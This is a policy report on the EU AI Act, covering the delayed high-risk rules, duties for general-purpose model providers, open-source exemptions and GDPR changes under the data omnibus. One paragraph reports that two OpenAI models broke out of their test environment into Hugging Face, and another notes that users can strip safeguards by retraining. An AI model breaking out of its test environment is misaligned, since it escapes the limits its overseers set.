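Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies whichever agency uses the system, so police can fall outside the Act when they do national-security work. None of the Act then applies, including the ban on predicting crime from personality traits. Statewatch quotes journalists who warned that police could use the exclusion to aim AI surveillance at climate protests. A force that also uses the software against ordinary crime must follow the Act, because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for the listed purposes.

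The scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, whom Statewatch cites, argues that the exclusion conflicts with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. EFF's 2024 paper does not mention this exclusion, which is wider than any of the law-enforcement exceptions.

At the borders, the EU is building profiling into its visa database and its new travel-authorisation system. Algorithms will help judge whether an applicant poses a security, illegal-immigration or epidemic risk. Both systems are among the large databases that have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act. Statewatch adds that the Act does not protect people outside the EU, where most applicants are when the software assesses them. They may still have rights under data-protection law and the EU Charter.

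### The AI omnibus and the delay

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, in a package that also included the separate data omnibus. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. It set these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for policing and border control. The previous date was 2 August 2026.
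- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The previous date was 2 August 2027.
- **2 August 2030** for older systems intended for public authorities. This date did not change.

The 2030 deadline is unchanged, but the omnibus lets more systems wait until then. Under the original Act, only systems in use or on sale before August 2026 qualified. Now systems put into use or on sale before December 2027 do too. A police force that installs a new profiling tool in November 2027 will have until August 2030 to comply, unless the maker significantly changes the tool's design. Without the omnibus, the duties would have applied from the first day.

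The Commission presented the package as a way to cut compliance costs and help European companies. The law's recitals give more specific reasons, which are that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. This is a fair argument for the makers of AI systems, who would have had to meet requirements without knowing how regulators would measure compliance. It is weaker for police forces, which do not need a technical standard to train the officers who oversee a system or to consider whom it might harm.

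EFF responded in December 2025, while the delay was still a proposal. It said that businesses would have to comply with rules that might soon be paused and later revived, and called this "complification" instead of simplification. The final law bears this out, since it postponed the deadline only in the last week, after companies had already had to prepare. But EFF's remark is a short passage in an article mainly about privacy law, and it discusses the burden on businesses without mentioning the people whom police profile.

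EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) listed policing and migration among the areas where high-risk AI can affect people. EDRi objected that the EU had weakened safeguards before they applied and without a proper impact assessment, and said this taught powerful companies that they could wait out a rule they disliked. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

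Until December 2027, the Act does not require police to assess how a permitted system affects people's rights or to assign trained staff to oversee it. Makers do not yet have to check their data for the bias that The Markup found. The rules on searching recorded footage for faces do not apply until then either. The omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply yet, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

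The ban in Article 5(1)(d) remains in force. National market-surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), though enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. For systems outside the ban, people must rely mainly on older law. The Law Enforcement Directive forbids profiling that leads to discrimination, and in a 2022 case on air-passenger data, the Court of Justice required a person to review every match the software produced.

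## General-purpose models and open-source exemptions

The AI omnibus did not delay the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. EFF appears to have published nothing on these rules, the code of practice that helps companies comply with them, or the exemptions for open-source developers. Readers can only infer its views from its statements on competition, copyright and privacy.

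### What model makers must do

The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its training exceeded the threshold.

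The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for the provider of such a model:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting when rights holders have opted out of having their work mined for data.
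4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Article 51 adds a class of models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires providers of these models to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models and their hardware from intruders, and test the models, including by attacking them to find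 weaknesses.

Since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and put additional questions to the makers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

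An incident had already shown why the reporting duty matters. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business-news report, reports that Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who had criticised Hungary's face-recognition law, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The report also notes that any person or organisation can now file a complaint with the AI Office, so EFF could use these rules even though it has not commented on them.

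### The two exemptions

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, meaning finished applications, from the Act if they are released under free and open-source licences, unless they are banned, high-risk or subject to the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". The Act imposes almost no obligations on other systems anyway, so the exemption has little effect. Police who use an open-source profiling tool must still follow the rules on predictive policing.

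Article 53(2) provides a broader exemption for open-source models. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. The table shows which obligations still apply.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
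|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

Developers who make money from a model can lose the exemption. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines, which exclude models licensed only for research, models whose licences require payment above a certain number of users, and models available only on platforms that show paid advertising. The guidelines allow a licence to forbid uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

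### A worked example

Suppose six researchers train a language model with 3 × 10^23 operations. They post the weights, architecture and instructions on a public repository, free of charge, under a licence that allows any use. They don't have to give regulators technical documentation, but they must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If they are volunteers, they could argue that they have no obligations, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A start-up would find that argument harder to make, since giving a model away can still be commercial.

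A company downloads the model, adapts it with 10^21 operations and charges €30 a month for a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the guidelines, it would become the provider of a new model only if it had used more than a third of the original computing, or 10^23 operations. It used a hundredth of that, so it is not the provider of a new model. But it is the provider of an AI system, and Article 2(12) does not exempt it because hiring tools are high-risk. From December 2027 it will have to document how the tool works and manage its risks. If it sold a writing assistant instead, it would have few obligations beyond the transparency duties.

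The researchers should keep their exemption even if the company charges customers, since they still charge nothing themselves. But they have no duty to tell the company how they tested the model or where its data came from, beyond the published summary. The exemption therefore moves work from the researchers, who gave the model away, to the company, which profits from it. This seems fair where the company can run its own tests, but less fair where only the researchers could answer its questions.

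If the researchers later charge companies while keeping the model free for universities, they lose the exemption. The rule on paid technical support is less clear. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page lists support as a way of monetising a model, but the guidelines allow paid support if customers can decline it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a small group that depends on support contracts cannot be certain it is exempt.

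### How much relief should open developers get?

EleutherAI, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future made the fullest case for a broad exemption during the negotiations, in their joint paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The paper responded to Parliament's draft, which Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* also criticised for a "one size fits all" approach to models.

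EleutherAI and its co-signatories argued that outsiders can inspect open models. When the photo app Lensa produced sexualised pictures of women, a journalist was able to search the open dataset behind its image model and find training pictures that made such output more likely. The group also argued that openness helps smaller developers compete. Of the 20 most popular generative-AI projects on GitHub at the time, individuals owned nine, universities and start-ups owned another nine, and large technology companies owned two.

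Their third argument was that nobody in a volunteer group with no legal existence can promise to keep files for a decade. Parliament's draft would have required ten years of record-keeping and a quality-management system, but EleutherAI itself spent almost three years as such a group.

The Lensa example supports open data more than open weights. Article 53(2) does not require developers to release their training data, so a company can qualify for the exemption while withholding the data the journalist needed. The mandatory summary provides only part of that information. The GitHub figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a popular project may adapt a model that a large company paid to train.

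One objection to a broad exemption is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block an abusive customer, repair a fault or shut the model down. A developer can do none of this to downloaded copies, so an order from the AI Office to withdraw the model would come too late. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. These are good reasons to test the most capable models before release, which is when Article 55 requires the work to start, but not to demand paperwork from the makers of small ones.

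Another objection is that companies may try to escape their duties by calling a model open while keeping control of it through the licence. The Commission's tests for licences and payment address this, but a large company could still give away a model below the systemic-risk threshold, meet every condition and earn its money from other services.

The final Act is close to what the open developers wanted. They had accepted baseline duties for every model, including risk assessment and technical documentation, and heavier duties for models that were commercial or above a threshold. Article 53(2) exempts open models even from the documentation duty. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open Source AI* (2024) nevertheless criticised the Act as a burden on open development. Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025) shows that supporters of open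 source can disagree, since Mozilla had long campaigned for duties on the makers of large models.

### Where EFF would probably stand

EFF came closest to addressing these topics in 2024, when it called for supporting open-source projects and countering a generative-AI oligopoly, in which a few companies supply the hardware, computing power and models behind most AI applications.

EFF has taken more specific positions in the United States. In 2025 it opposed A.B. 412, a California bill that would have made developers of generative AI document the copyrighted works in their training data and answer questions from rights holders. EFF argued that small developers could not comply, partly because there is no complete register of copyright owners, and that the bill would strengthen the largest companies. It has also defended the open release of model weights in comments to the US government.

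EFF would probably welcome the relief in Article 53(2), which spares small developers a cost that large ones can easily bear. Its view of the training summary is harder to guess. The summary requirement also covers open models, so EFF's worry about small developers is relevant. But Article 53 requires only a general account of the content, not a list of every protected work, so EFF could consistently oppose the California bill and accept the European rule. EFF's position on copyright doesn't indicate how it would view the safety duties in Article 55.

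### Personal data and the data omnibus

EFF is much stricter about personal data in training sets than about copyrighted works. In its December 2025 article on the Commission's omnibus proposals, EFF objected to a change in the GDPR that would treat AI development as a "legitimate interest". The GDPR lets a company with a legitimate interest use personal data without consent, unless the person's rights outweigh that interest. EFF warned that the change would give AI companies a broad legal basis for using personal data unless individuals object.

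EFF also criticised an exemption for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Companies would have to try to keep such data out and make proportionate efforts to remove any they found, but EFF said nobody could tell what would count as proportionate. The exemption might then let an AI system handle sensitive data that a less risky program without AI could not.

The Commission hopes to cut costs and speed up AI development in Europe. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029 for the whole package. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, although lawyers dispute whether they may, and that the new clause would settle the legal question. A developer who collects billions of web pages can hardly avoid picking up some sensitive data.

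The national governments agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data, dropping the change that EFF had called the most striking. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, they also rejected the one idea EFF liked, automatic browser signals that would spare people from cookie banners. They kept the clause on AI training.

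Two days later the Vienna privacy group noyb, whose analysis of the package EFF had cited, called that clause a "digital expropriation" in a statement on AI and said it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That may go too far, because the clause refers to the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest, which requires companies to weigh people's rights. noyb is more persuasive about the safeguards. The Council added a reference to the right to object, but that right already exists, and the clause would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company and can hardly object to a use of their data that they do not know about.

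Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Both could be right if Germany accepted the AI clause but opposed the package for other reasons. That would fit the German complaints Rudl describes, which mainly concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

The proposal is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament have submitted more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating the final text with the governments only after that.
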